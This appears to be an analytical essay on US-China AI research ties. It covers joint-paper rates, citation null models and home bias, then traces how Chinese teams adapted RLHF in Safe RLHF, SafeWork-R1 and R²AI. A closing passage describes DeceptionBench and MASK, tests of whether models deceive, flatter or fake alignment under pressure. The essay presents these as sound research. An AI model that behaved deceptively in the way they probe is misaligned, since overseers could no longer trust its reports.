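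Something similar has happened in science as a whole. According to Scientific American, Chinese researchers wrote 26.6% of their papers, or about 110,000, with foreign co-authors in 2018. By 2023 that share had dropped by 7.2%, mainly because a smaller share was written with Americans, but China's total output had almost doubled to 759,000 papers. Even if the 7.2% means percentage points, the number of papers with foreign co-authors rose to about 147,000.

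Some studies measure joint US-China papers as a share of international collaborations instead of all papers. Kan and Meghjani, in *US-China tension fuels decoupling in tech research, study shows*, report an Australian Strategic Policy Institute analysis of 74 technologies, not only AI. Americans took part in a quarter of China's international collaborations, down from over half ten years earlier. That share can fall because Chinese researchers work less with Americans or because they work more with researchers from other countries.

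The number of joint papers is the right figure for estimating how many shared projects exist. Joint papers as a share of each country's total are better for estimating how much that country's research involves the other. A careful analyst publishes the count and both national totals, so that readers can calculate whichever rate they need. Zhou and colleagues published their study in November 2026, but their data end in 2021, so the study can't show what happened after rivalry sharpened in 2022.

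### Whether collaboration makes papers better

AlShebli and colleagues found that AI papers attract more citations when the United States and China collaborate. They assigned each paper to the country of its last author, who usually heads the laboratory, and called it joint if a co-author worked in the other country. A paper with a British last author therefore did not count as joint, even if it had American and Chinese co-authors. They compared each joint paper with papers that had no co-author from the other country but matched it in year, last author's institution and team size, since joint teams tend to be larger.

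Throughout 2000–2021, papers led from China gained more citations in their first two years if they had an American co-author. For papers led from the United States, a Chinese co-author made no difference in the first decade of that period but brought significantly more citations in the last five years.

Stronger researchers may be more likely to collaborate abroad. To test this, AlShebli and colleagues compared papers with the same last author, and the advantage remained. The reputation of the laboratory's head is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, but one person's projects can differ a lot in quality. Suppose a professor has ten projects, two that will get 30 citations and eight that will get 10, whoever works on them. If only the two promising projects attract a foreign partner, the joint papers will average 30 citations and the others 10, even though the partners added nothing.

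The advantage could also come from a larger audience, since a Chinese co-author may tell colleagues in China about an American paper, and they may then cite it. AlShebli and colleagues repeated the analysis without "home citations", which for American-led papers are citations from American papers. The advantage persisted, but this test still included citations from China. Counting only citations from third countries would be a better check.

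Joint papers were more likely to appear at five leading AI conferences. This is harder to explain by publicity, because reviewers there don't see the authors' names. But acceptance doesn't show whether the partnership improved a paper or the project was promising from the start.

Papers written with partners from other countries also show this advantage. American-led papers gained from British, Canadian and Australian partners, though they gained most from Chinese ones. Chinese-led papers gained more from partners in several other countries, including India and South Korea, than from Americans. Selection could explain some or all of these gains, but testing this would require a measure of each project's quality from before the partners joined, such as reviewers' scores on a grant proposal. The study covers all AI research, so the advantage may be larger or smaller in safety research.

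### Computing a rate for safety papers

ETO publishes yearly counts of joint safety papers, though its two posts on safety research don't give the rate of joint papers. The counts are in a free dataset, *Cross-Border Tech Research Metrics*, which lists AI safety as a separate field and also supplies data to the Country Activity Tracker. National totals are in a companion dataset, *Country AI Activity Metrics*.

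A researcher can compute the rate by taking the US–China rows for AI safety, keeping the years that ETO marks as complete, and dividing once by the American safety total and once by the Chinese one. A missing year may mean fewer than 25 joint papers, so a researcher should not enter it as zero. Repeating the calculation for all AI research would show whether safety researchers collaborate more or less than others. Adding a separate Hong Kong row to the Chinese one would count some papers twice, because a paper with authors in Hong Kong, Beijing and Boston belongs to both.

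Applying the rates of joint papers in all AI research to safety papers gives contradictory counts. ETO's 2025 post implies about 13,500 American and 5,400 Chinese safety papers from 2018 to 2023. In the National Science Board's data on all AI research, 10.2% of American papers and 5.0% of Chinese papers were joint. The American rate would give about 1,380 joint safety papers, and the Chinese rate about 270. A joint paper counts in both countries' totals, so the two rates can't both hold for safety, where American papers outnumber Chinese ones.

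The tables also include the classifier's mistakes, which could be more or less common among joint papers than among safety papers in general. A researcher can use CSET's labels for OpenAlex to list the individual papers and choose how to count Hong Kong, dual affiliations and foreign-owned laboratories. There are probably few enough joint papers to read every abstract and remove the misclassified ones.

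Concordia AI's database of Chinese papers is the place to start for frontier safety. It is small enough that one person could check a month of papers for American affiliations by hand. This would give the share of Chinese frontier safety papers written jointly with American institutions. Finding the share of American papers written jointly with Chinese institutions would also require a list of American papers chosen by the same rule.

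## Comparing citations and joint papers with what size alone predicts

When two countries publish more papers, their researchers usually write more of them together and cite each other more often, even if they are no more interested in each other's work. China's share of the world's AI papers rose from under 5% in 2000 to nearly 36% in 2025 (Hung, 2025, *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*). A randomly chosen AI paper was therefore at least seven times as likely to be Chinese in 2025 as in 2000.

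To separate two countries' interest in each other's research from the effect of their size, researchers compare the number of citations or joint papers between them with a null model, a randomised network that estimates how many there would be from size alone. They have done this for AI research and for science as a whole, but apparently not for AI safety.

### The simple expectation

A joint paper makes one link between each pair of countries on it. A country's link total is the number of links it has with all other countries. The simplest null model uses only these totals:

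expected links = (American total × Chinese total) ÷ (2 × all links in the world)

The 2 is there because every link counts towards two countries' totals. Suppose there are 10,000 links, so that all the countries' totals add up to 20,000. The United States has 4,000 links and China has 3,000. China's total is 15% of 20,000, so if American researchers chose foreign partners at random, about 15% of their 4,000 links, or 600, would be with China. If the actual number is 500, the two countries collaborate 83% as much as their size predicts.

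If every country's total doubles, the expected number of US–China joint papers also doubles, from 600 to 1,200. If the actual number rises from 500 to 800, it has grown by 60% but fallen from 83% to 67% of the expected number.

Correcting for size can change which of two relationships looks closer. In 2021, researchers in France wrote 198 AI papers with researchers in Italy and 52 with researchers in Tunisia, according to *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026). But Italy had 3,630 international collaborations and Tunisia had 352, so France accounted for about 5% of Italy's and 15% of Tunisia's.

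This kind of null model can't detect when two countries cut back on collaboration with all countries. In the first example, suppose the United States and China each halve their joint work with every country, including each other. Their totals fall to 2,000 and 1,500, the world has 6,750 links, and the expected number of US–China links is 222. The actual number is 250, which is 113% of the expected number, up from 83%, even though the two countries write half as many papers together. An analyst should therefore publish the raw counts next to the comparison.

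### Keeping the number of partners as well

The simple formula wrongly allows a country to have links with itself. In the example, it gives the United States 800 links with itself, which can't occur in a network of international collaborations. Those 800 must go to other countries, so 600 is too low an expectation for US–China links. *Analytical maximum-likelihood method to detect patterns in real networks* (Squartini and Garlaschelli, 2011) also shows that in networks where a link is either present or absent, the formula can give two well-connected members a probability of being linked that is greater than one.

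A country's link total also doesn't show how many partners it has. A country with 300 links might have 100 with each of three neighbours or two with each of 150 countries. Mastrandrea, Squartini and colleagues (2013), in *Enhanced reconstruction of weighted networks from strengths and degrees*, found that models based on link totals alone spread the links over far too many partners. Their proposed model, which keeps both each country's link total and its number of partners, fitted ten of the twelve test networks better, including world trade. In the other two, nearly every member was linked to every other, so the number of partners added no information.

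This maximum-entropy model assigns probabilities to possible networks in the most random way that matches the known totals on average. Each country has two numbers, *x*, which governs how many partners it has, and *y*, which governs how many links it has with them. For countries 1 and 2, the probability of no links is proportional to 1, and the probability of *w* links (*w* ≥ 1) is proportional to *x*₁*x*₂(*y*₁*y*₂)^*w*. A computer adjusts the *x* and *y* values until every country's expected number of partners and expected link total match the real ones.

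Gallo and colleagues fitted this model to each year's data and generated 500 random networks per year. They then calculated a z-score for each pair of countries:

z = (observed links − average in the random networks) ÷ standard deviation in the random networks

The standard deviation measures how much the number of links varies from one random network to the next. A z-score of −1 means the observed number is one standard deviation below the expected number.

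### What Gallo and colleagues found

Gallo and colleagues used 1,992,760 AI papers from OpenAlex, published from 1990 to 2021, and 1,239,696 papers from other fields that cite them, published up to 2023. They discarded papers with no author location. This may have removed many papers, since Hung reports that OpenAlex has affiliations for only about 51% of AI publications. Missing affiliations could distort the comparison if they are unevenly distributed, because only random gaps would lower the observed and expected numbers together.

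The United States and China collaborate and cite each other less than the model predicts, and both shortfalls widened between 2000 and 2021. The raw numbers of joint papers and citations rose steadily over the same years, and since 2008 no other pair of countries has had more of either.

Gallo and colleagues also mapped each country's unusually strong ties, those with an average z-score above 2 from 2017 to 2021. The United States had such ties with 46 countries in South America, Europe, Africa and Asia. China had a similar number of international collaborations but strong ties with only 17 countries, mostly neighbours or countries with historical connections, such as Pakistan, Vietnam and Hong Kong, which the study counts separately. The US–China tie did not meet this threshold.

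Britain and Germany have moved closer to the United States and away from China, while India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan have done the reverse. France, Italy, Canada and Japan, among others, have moved closer to both, and Gallo and colleagues suggest that these countries could act as bridges.

The numbers don't establish their conclusion that the United States and China are "holding back" on collaboration. Researchers may work together less than a random network predicts because they study different topics, live far apart or write in different languages. The AI papers also end in 2021, so the study can't cover later developments such as the "strategic bifurcation" that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe for 2022–2025.

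### How far the result depends on the model

A z-score can grow with the volume of research even when the proportional gap stays the same. This happens when the standard deviation grows more slowly than the expected number. In many random processes, such as counting heads in coin tosses, the standard deviation grows roughly with the square root of the expected number. The table shows a constant shortfall of 20% under two assumptions about the standard deviation.

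| Expected links | Observed links | z if the standard deviation is the square root of the expected number | z if the standard deviation equals the expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | −2 | −0.2 |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | −20 | −0.2 |

The maximum-entropy model is close to the last column. Under its formula, when two countries have many expected links, the standard deviation is about as large as the expected number. The z-score is then roughly the observed number divided by the expected number, minus one. The widening gap between the United States and China therefore reflects a growing proportional shortfall, and larger volumes alone would not have produced it.

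The large standard deviation also makes a z-score of 2 hard to reach. A pair with many expected links needs about three times the expected number to reach it, so two countries could collaborate twice as much as the model predicts and still not appear among the strong ties.

Gallo and colleagues ran two checks on their model because its random networks vary so much. The model matches each country's link total only on average, so China may have many more or many fewer links in any one random network than it really has. This variation makes real departures from the model look less significant.

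Their first check, a variance correction, uses regression to estimate how much of the variation in a pair's links comes from variation in the two countries' totals. Removing that part reduces the standard deviation, and the US–China gap becomes more significant. The second check replaces the model with a rewiring algorithm. The algorithm picks two links, for example US–France and China–Japan, and swaps partners to make US–Japan and China–France. After many swaps the network is random, but every country keeps its real total number of links. The US–China gap widened in this version.

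The findings about other countries were less stable. Under rewiring, no country moved closer to both the United States and China, and Canada, Italy and Japan moved closer to neither. Whether any country counts as a bridge between the two therefore depends on the choice of null model, although Gallo and colleagues consider the rewiring less reliable because it is slow to randomize pairs with very many links.

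Neither check deals with a more serious problem. The maximum-entropy model predicts an enormous number of links between very large countries. Suppose an invented world has two giants, the United States and China, and 20 small countries, and every country has links with every other. The value of *y* is 0.999 for each giant and 0.9 for each small country. If two countries are certain to have at least one link, the expected number of links between them is 1 ÷ (1 − *y*₁*y*₂). That gives 500 links between the giants and about ten between a giant and a small country. Each giant has about 700 links in total, and the totals for all 22 countries add up to about 3,800.

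The simple formula, applied to the same totals, predicts only about 130 links between the two largest countries, or about 180 when corrected for the lack of links within countries. A real count of 250 would therefore suggest an unusually close relationship under the simple formula but an unusually distant one under the maximum-entropy model.

This could account for part of what Gallo and colleagues found. China grew from a minor producer of AI research into a very large one during the period they studied, so the expected number of US–China links would have risen more steeply under the model than under the simple formula. They also found that the largest producers in general, and the largest within Europe, were moving apart. That may be real, but the model would tend to produce the same pattern even if it weren't. The rewiring algorithm doesn't resolve this, because its rules are designed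 to make every possible table of link numbers equally likely, which gives similarly high expected numbers for very large producers. The contrast between 46 strong ties and 17 is more reliable, because the United States and China have similar link totals and therefore similar expected numbers of links.

Anyone with the OpenAlex data could recalculate the US–China trend with the simple formula. Until someone does, the best independent evidence is *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Its model multiplies the publication counts of two cities and adjusts for distance and each city's general tendency to collaborate. Whatever remains is a preference between the two countries. The US–China preference was close to zero, sometimes negative, and had declined since 2015. This supports the direction of Gallo and colleagues'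 result for recent years, but the study covers all of science.

### Who cites whom

Gallo and colleagues add together citations in both directions, so their results can't show which country cites the other more. Wu and colleagues kept the directions separate and found that Chinese papers have a much stronger tendency to cite American work than American papers have to cite Chinese work, which is almost none. Their model accounts for the number of papers in each city, how often each city's work is cited overall, the distance between the cities, and the time between the citing and cited papers.

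Wu and colleagues studied 39.35 million journal articles from 2000 to 2022, covering all fields. They report the same asymmetry across disciplines but don't give separate results for AI. They also exclude conference papers, which matters more for AI than for most fields because many leading AI results appear at conferences.

Patents provide some evidence on AI itself. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026) finds that Chinese AI patents cite American patents more intensively than other Chinese patents do, while American AI patents cite Chinese patents less intensively than other American patents do. The imbalance is largest in algorithms and data-intensive work, the part of AI closest to safety research. But inventors and patent offices also cite for legal reasons, so the imbalance may differ in size for papers.

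If American papers cite Chinese work less than size alone predicts, Americans may be overlooking it, but there are other possible causes. The older literature on a topic may be mostly American, in which case researchers in both countries will cite it heavily. Chinese researchers generally read English, while few American researchers read Chinese. Differences in quality or topic could also contribute.

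### Two opposite findings about citations at home

The more researchers cite papers from their own country, a tendency called home bias, the smaller the share of their citations that goes to foreign papers. Studies of home bias are therefore also relevant to exchange between countries. Two recent studies of science as a whole reach different conclusions about whether China's home bias is growing.

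Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Paper tiger?*, examined citations to articles in 461 leading journals. Chinese papers received 57.2% of their citations from China. If size alone mattered, that figure would be about 15%, China's share of the world's papers. The difference is a home bias of 42.3 percentage points, the largest of any major country, compared with 15.9 points for the United States. China's bias had risen from 28.5 points at the start of the study period, which ran from 2000 to 2021.

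Deng, Ma and Liu (2026), in *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact*, analyzed about 45 million papers and reached the opposite conclusion. They shuffled the citations at random while keeping the publication years and each paper's numbers of references and citations received. They then divided the observed share of domestic citations by the share in the shuffled networks. China's ratio stayed above one but had been falling for about 15 years.

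The two studies use different papers, but the choice between a difference and a ratio could by itself produce their disagreement. If a country grows rapidly and its expected share of home citations rises from 5% to 25% while its actual share rises from 20% to 50%, the difference grows from 15 points to 25, but the ratio falls from four to two. The highest possible ratio also falls as a country grows. With an expected share of 25%, the ratio can't exceed four, because no country can receive more than 100% of its citations from home.

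Both measures are valid, but on the same data one can show China becoming more insular while the other shows it becoming less so. Anyone who reports a home bias for safety research should give the observed and expected shares, so that readers can calculate both measures.

### What a citation shows

A citation shows that the authors knew of a work and chose to list it. They may have used its method, tested their own system against it or argued that it was wrong. They may also have added it to please a reviewer, or copied it from another reference list without reading it. Citation counts treat all of these alike, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge about their own counts.

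Qiu and colleagues write that citations can serve ceremonial, political or strategic purposes, and suspect that this affects domestic citations more than foreign ones. They found that in countries with a strong home bias, domestic citations were less likely than foreign ones to connect papers on related topics. If that holds for AI safety, a Chinese citation of an American paper may be better evidence of use than a Chinese citation of another Chinese paper. But the finding is an average over many fields, so it is a poor guide to any single citation.

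Joint papers create a different problem under full counting. A Chinese paper that cites joint work by Tsinghua and Berkeley adds a Chinese citation of American research, even if its authors were citing their Tsinghua colleagues. A researcher who leaves Stanford for Peking University and cites their own old paper also adds to this count, without learning anything from researchers in America. Wu and colleagues removed self-citations for this kind of reason.

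### A protocol for safety papers

No published study appears to have sorted the references in AI safety papers by both country and purpose. The closest is probably Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, who built a network from 6,442 papers at twelve conferences. They studied the divide between safety and ethics research, not the one between countries. Two or three people could do a first study in a few weeks:

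1. Choose one year and one definition of safety research, and apply it to both countries. Set aside papers with authors in both.
2. Draw 100 papers at random from each country, then ten references at random from each paper. Taking the same number from every paper prevents a few long surveys from dominating the sample.
3. Assign each cited work to a country by its authors' affiliations. Look up missing affiliations by hand, include technical posts on company websites, and keep separate categories for joint papers, self-citations and works whose origin is unclear.
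4. Have two people read the passage around each citation and independently record its purpose.
5. Compare each country's share of the references with its share of the safety papers that authors could have cited.

For the fourth step, a short list of purposes is easier to apply consistently than a long one.

| Purpose | When to choose it |
|---|---|
| Use | The authors employ the cited method, data, code or model |
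| Comparison | They measure their results against the cited work |
| Criticism | They dispute the cited work or try to show that it fails |
| Background | They rely on it for a specific fact or argument |
| Courtesy | It appears in a string of references and nothing in the text depends on it |

Wherever possible, the readers should not know the cited paper's country, since someone who expects American influence may be more likely to find it. They should also report how often they agreed, corrected for chance. If they agreed on 80% of citations and would have agreed on 40% by guessing, their score is (80 − 40) ÷ (100 − 40), or about 0.67, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model could do the first pass on a larger sample, with people checking some of its answers.

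The comparison in the last step works only for references to safety papers, because safety authors also cite much general AI research. Under ETO's broad definition, American authors accounted for 30% of safety articles and Chinese authors for 12%. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 references from each country are to safety papers. If 180 of the 400 in the Chinese sample are to American papers, that is 45%, one and a half times the American share of safety articles. If 24 of the 400 in the American sample are to Chinese papers, that is 6%, half the Chinese share.

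Each country's share of the literature should be calculated for the years that authors cite. China's output of frontier safety papers has grown quickly, so much of it is too recent to appear in a typical reference list. Comparing citations with China's current share would make American authors seem to neglect Chinese work more than they do. Deng and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping publication years fixed in their shuffling.

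The purposes of the citations could then change how the imbalance looks. If Chinese authors used 36 of the 180 American works they cited (20%) and American authors used 12 of the 24 Chinese works they cited (50%), Chinese authors would still cite American safety research far more often, but a larger share of the American citations would reflect real use. That second finding would be fragile because it rests on only 24 citations. Even the 6% would have a margin of error of more than two percentage points, since references from the same paper tend to resemble one another. A more efficient way to study American use of Chinese work in detail would be to start from a list of Chinese safety papers and read every American paper that cites them.

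## Tracing how Chinese researchers adopt and change Western alignment methods

A citation count can show that Chinese researchers cite American safety papers, but not what they do with the ideas. To find that out, someone has to follow one method from paper to paper and compare the details:

1. Find the earliest paper that describes the method, and note the date of its first public version.
2. List the papers that cite it, and keep those with authors at Chinese institutions.
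3. Search other Chinese papers for the method's name, since some authors use a method without citing its source.
4. Compare the procedures step by step, including the mathematics, the starting model, the training data and the tests.
5. Check whether the later team reused code, prompts or data.

The evidence can point to copying, modification or independent discovery.

| Evidence | Copying | Modification | Independent discovery |
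|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | The later team started after the source was public | The later team started after the source was public | The work began before the source was public, or at about the same time |
| Citations | The authors cite the source, or use its name for the method | The authors cite the source and explain what they changed | The authors don't cite the source, or mention it only as similar work |
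| Procedure | The steps and settings match | Most steps match, but at least one important step differs | The problem matches, but the steps and notation differ |
| Code and data | The same files or prompts appear in both | Some of the same files or prompts appear, with additions | The two projects have no files in common |

Shared arbitrary details are the best evidence of copying. Two teams that want a safer chatbot may independently think of training a second model to score its answers, but they are very unlikely to misspell the same word in the same test question. A missing citation is only weak evidence of independence, because authors sometimes forget to cite a source or think a method is too familiar to need a citation.

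### The RLHF objective

RLHF is a good method to trace because its source is clear. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published the paper that later researchers usually cite. In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic applied the method to instruction-following language models.

Once developers have a reward model, they train the language model to maximise this quantity:

average of [*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β × KL(π, π_ref)

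Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is the model's answer and *r* is the reward model's score. The model in training is π, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model it started from. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln[π(*y*|*x*) ÷ π_ref(*y*|*x*)] over the answers π gives. It is zero when the two models give every answer with the same probability, and it grows as those probabilities diverge.

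β sets how strongly training penalizes this drift. Suppose the starting model gives answers A and B equally often, and A scores one point higher. The best probability for A is then 1/(1 + e^(−1/β)), so the trained model gives A 73% of the time when β is 1 and more than 99.99% of the time when β is 0.1. Developers want some penalty because the reward model only estimates what people like, and a language model that drifts too far can end up giving strange answers that happen to score well.

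### What Peking University changed

A single score combines helpfulness and safety, which can conflict. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is safer, so a person choosing the "better" answer must decide which quality matters more. Anthropic researchers described this conflict in 2022. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), from Peking University, proposed asking people about the two qualities separately, training a model for each, and balancing them during training.

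Their labelling followed *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset paper by much the same team. Workers first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe only if it raised no concern in any of them. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

The reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings exactly as in ordinary RLHF. The new part was a cost model, which gives more harmful answers a higher score *C*. For each pair, the team trained it to minimise:

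−ln σ(*C*₁ − *C*₂) − ln σ(*s*₁*C*₁) − ln σ(*s*₂*C*₂)

Answer 1 is the more harmful one, σ(*z*) means 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), and *s* is +1 for an answer that workers marked unsafe and −1 for a safe one. The first term trains the model to rank the answers by harm. The other two train it to give unsafe answers a positive cost and safe answers a negative one. If the model gives an unsafe answer a cost of 2, the term for that answer is 0.13, but if the cost is −2, the term is 2.13.

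Without those last two terms, a cost of zero would have no meaning. Rankings depend only on the differences between costs, so adding ten to every cost would leave them unchanged. The team needed a meaningful zero because they wanted to make the model as helpful as possible while keeping the cost of every answer at or below zero.

Guaranteeing this for every possible answer is impractical, so Dai and colleagues limited the average instead. They required *J*_C, the average cost plus a constant *d*, to be at most zero. A larger *d* makes the limit stricter. If *J*_R is the average reward, the training problem becomes:

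minimise over the model, and maximise over λ ≥ 0: −*J*_R + λ*J*_C

The Lagrange multiplier λ works like a price on harm. While the model breaks the limit, the price rises and training concentrates on safety. Once the model meets the limit, the price falls and training can return to helpfulness. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that handle images, gives the rule for updating the price:

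ln λ_new = ln λ + α × λ × *J*_C

If λ is 1 and the step size α is 0.1, the new λ is 1.22 when *J*_C is 2 and 0.82 when *J*_C is −2. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), a later dataset paper, says the team also divides the whole training loss by 1 + λ. Reward and cost therefore count equally when λ is 1, while cost has 80% of the weight when λ is 4.

The Chinese team behind Safe RLHF kept the penalty for drifting from the starting model (the KL penalty), but the method's main equation omits it, so a reader who compared only the equations might miss it. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes the penalty as part of the original method, and *Safe RLHF-V* includes it in both the reward and the cost.

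### The data and the results

Dai and colleagues started from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, which is Meta's LLaMA-7B model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples from Stanford. They ran three rounds of training. Before the second and third rounds, they looked for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added those prompts to the training set.

The share of answers that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on the team's evaluation prompts. In human comparisons, the final model gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual scale of Elo, a rating system from chess, these gains mean people would prefer the final model to the original about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

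The team tested the two main changes separately. Workers agreed with each other 61.65% of the time when they gave a single overall preference, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they were asked about each separately. To test the multiplier, the team replaced it with a fixed weight on the cost, which was subtracted from the reward, and tried seven weights from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved either helpfulness or safety but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as Safe RLHF.

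These comparisons support the team's claim that an adjustable penalty is better than a fixed one, though GPT-4 was the judge and the team used only one small model. The team wrote many of the evaluation prompts around the same 14 harm categories that it used in training, and also held back a tenth of the prompts from each search for weaknesses to use in the evaluation. The 2.45% figure therefore shows that the model learned to handle the kinds of requests it trained on, but is weaker evidence about attacks that nobody on the team had thought of.

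### Classifying Safe RLHF

Safe RLHF is a clear case of modification, because Dai and colleagues cite their sources and explain each change.

| Part of Safe RLHF | Source | What the team did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | RLHF papers from OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic | Kept it, but only for helpfulness |
| Penalty for drift | The same papers | Kept it |
| Conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness | Anthropic papers from 2022 | Took it as the problem to solve |
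| Limit on average cost | Earlier research on safe reinforcement learning | Applied it to language models |
| Cost model with a meaningful zero | The team's own work | Added it |
| Starting model and fine-tuning data | Meta and Stanford | Reused them |
| Automatic judge | OpenAI's GPT-4 | Used it alongside human judges |

Researchers had already used separate models for separate qualities, including a safety classifier at DeepMind in 2022. Dai and colleagues tested the classifier approach and found it much less effective than their own at reducing harm. They also cite Meta's Llama 2 as an example of methods that need manually set weights to combine different scores.

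Llama 2 came out in July 2023, and *BeaverTails* is dated the same month. *BeaverTails* already describes a cost model and an adjustable multiplier, so the Peking University team may have arrived at separate scores without knowing about Meta's. But *BeaverTails* also cites the Safe RLHF paper, which did not appear until October, so the team either cited unfinished work or revised *BeaverTails* later. Settling who was first would require reading the first version of each paper, since a preprint's date may be months older than some of its text.

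Researchers have in turn modified Safe RLHF. Much of this work addresses a weakness in its limit on *average* cost. If 99 answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, so the model satisfies a limit of zero even though one answer is extremely harmful. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two responses. HC-RLHF requires the limit to hold with high statistical confidence, and RAD restricts the whole distribution of costs instead of the average.

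Others tried to simplify training. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) combines the cost limit with direct preference optimisation, a Stanford technique that trains on people's choices without reinforcement learning. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty. A project that traces only the route from RLHF to China would miss all of this work, which began with a Chinese modification.

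### SafeWork-R1 and the 45-degree idea

Tracing is harder when authors cite less, as a more recent case shows. *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety and capability should rise together, so that on a chart with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical one, each new model stays close to the 45-degree diagonal. *R²AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that short departures are tolerable, but that a long period below the line raises the risk of catastrophe and a position above it may hold back innovation unnecessarily.

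Despite its name, the law is advice to developers rather than an observed regularity. The angle also depends on the units. If a laboratory changes its safety scale from 0–100 to 0–10, the same progress makes a much flatter line. Nobody has established how much safety should equal one unit of capability.

Yang and colleagues draw on several foreign sources, including Anthropic's policy of requiring stronger safeguards for more capable models and work by the American computer scientist Judea Pearl on levels of causal reasoning. They also cite red lines from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists meet. The diagonal appears to be their own contribution.

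Shanghai AI Lab's *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes an attempt to put the idea into practice. The laboratory started from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that handles text and images, and trained it in four stages:

1. It learned to reason at length from worked examples.
2. Reinforcement learning improved its general abilities, and then its safety, values and general abilities together.
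3. Further training shortened its reasoning, because long reasoning about a harmful request can itself contain harmful material.
4. It learned to search for information and to report how confident it was in an answer.

Separate automatic graders for safety, values and knowledge replaced the single reward model. To train the values grader, the laboratory worked with experts in the humanities and social sciences to list more than 70 kinds of situation, then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write scenarios for them.

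The average score on four safety tests rose from 63.4% to 89.2%, compared with 84.1% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 75.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, both leading models at the time. Scores on seven general tests improved by an average of 13.45%. The laboratory built a second version from a DeepSeek model. Its rate of harmful answers on one test fell from 62.0% to 0.2% and its score on a mathematics competition rose from 67.1% to 74.2%, but it lost about one point on two other tests of science and mathematics.

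The results show that a developer can improve safety and capability in the same model, but not that either improvement caused the other, because Shanghai AI Lab trained the model directly on both. A better test would compare two models with the same capability training, only one of which also had safety training. The lab did compare models this way for reasoning length, and the model with shorter reasoning scored higher on safety and values.

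### What SafeWork-R1 borrowed

The SafeWork-R1 report mentions RLHF in its first paragraph as an earlier method that the laboratory wanted to improve on, but its reference list contains neither the original RLHF papers nor Safe RLHF. A citation database would therefore show no direct link between SafeWork-R1 and the best-known method in Western alignment.

The mathematics could mislead in the opposite direction. In the fourth stage, Shanghai AI Lab used a Lagrange multiplier with this rule:

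λ_new = λ × exp[β(0.9 − *U*)]

*U* measures how reliable the model's confidence is. When it falls below 0.9, the multiplier rises and reliability counts for more in training. This closely resembles the adjustable multiplier in Safe RLHF, but the laboratory cites a 2022 paper on safe reinforcement learning instead, and uses the multiplier to balance accuracy against reliability. In the safety training stage, the laboratory adds four rewards with fixed weights, the type of approach that Dai and colleagues had found inferior.

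The two Chinese teams probably took the multiplier from the same older mathematics, though Safe RLHF may still have influenced SafeWork-R1. SafeWork-R1's director, Zhou Bowen, and its technical lead, Lu Chaochao, also co-wrote *R²AI*, which appeared two months later and cites Safe RLHF. They could have learned of Safe RLHF during those two months, but it was a well-known paper from Beijing and had been public for almost two years when SafeWork-R1 appeared.

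The penalty for drift also changed. In RLHF, it measures the distance from the original model. In the algorithm used to train SafeWork-R1, it measures the distance from the model at the previous update, so the model can move far from the original through many small updates. Some of the laboratory's researchers had published that algorithm two months earlier.

In this case, the Western contribution is much clearer in the data than in the citations. Besides GPT-4o, the laboratory used Google's Gemini 2.0 to write answers for people to label, and the American dataset WildGuard to train the safety grader. It also used Chinese models, tests and training techniques.

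### Three recent comparisons

*R²AI* is a proposal for keeping an AI system safe as it changes. It draws on the Guaranteed Safe AI agenda, which David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others published in 2024. Under that agenda, developers would define what counts as safe and then produce a mathematical proof, or something close to one, that a system meets the definition.

The citation in the opening paragraph of *R²AI* is one of six in a row, all for the general point that advanced AI could be dangerous. A later citation shows real use. Sun and colleagues write M for the set of safe systems and A_t for their system at time *t*, and make two assumptions:

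- At some time *t*₀, the system is in M.
- If A_t is in M, there is a way of updating it so that A_(t+1) is also in M.

By induction, the system then stays safe at every later time. The Chinese team lists Guaranteed Safe AI among the techniques that could make the first assumption true. The second is the team's own addition. They argue that methods like Guaranteed Safe AI struggle when new dangers keep appearing, and propose that the system learn to defend itself while a simulated attacker continually tests it.

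*R²AI* modifies the original and states openly where it disagrees, but the modification is unproven. The induction is valid, but satisfying its second assumption would require solving most of the problem of AI safety, and the paper offers a design for doing so without evidence that the design works.

DeceptionBench, a test from Peking University, covers 180 scenarios in five categories, including flattery and pretending to be aligned. In *Mitigating Deceptive Alignment via Self-Monitoring*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) first give a model a neutral prompt to find out what it tends to do. They then add a goal and check whether the model's reasoning and actions become inconsistent or deceptive.

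DeceptionBench, from a Peking University team, is similar to MASK, an American test that *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) cites. MASK first establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. MASK came out in March 2025 and DeceptionBench in May. The Peking University team could have read MASK and adapted its method in those two months, but they could also have designed their test before MASK appeared. If DeceptionBench cites MASK or shares prompts with it, that would suggest the team modified MASK. Otherwise, the pair should remain unclassified.

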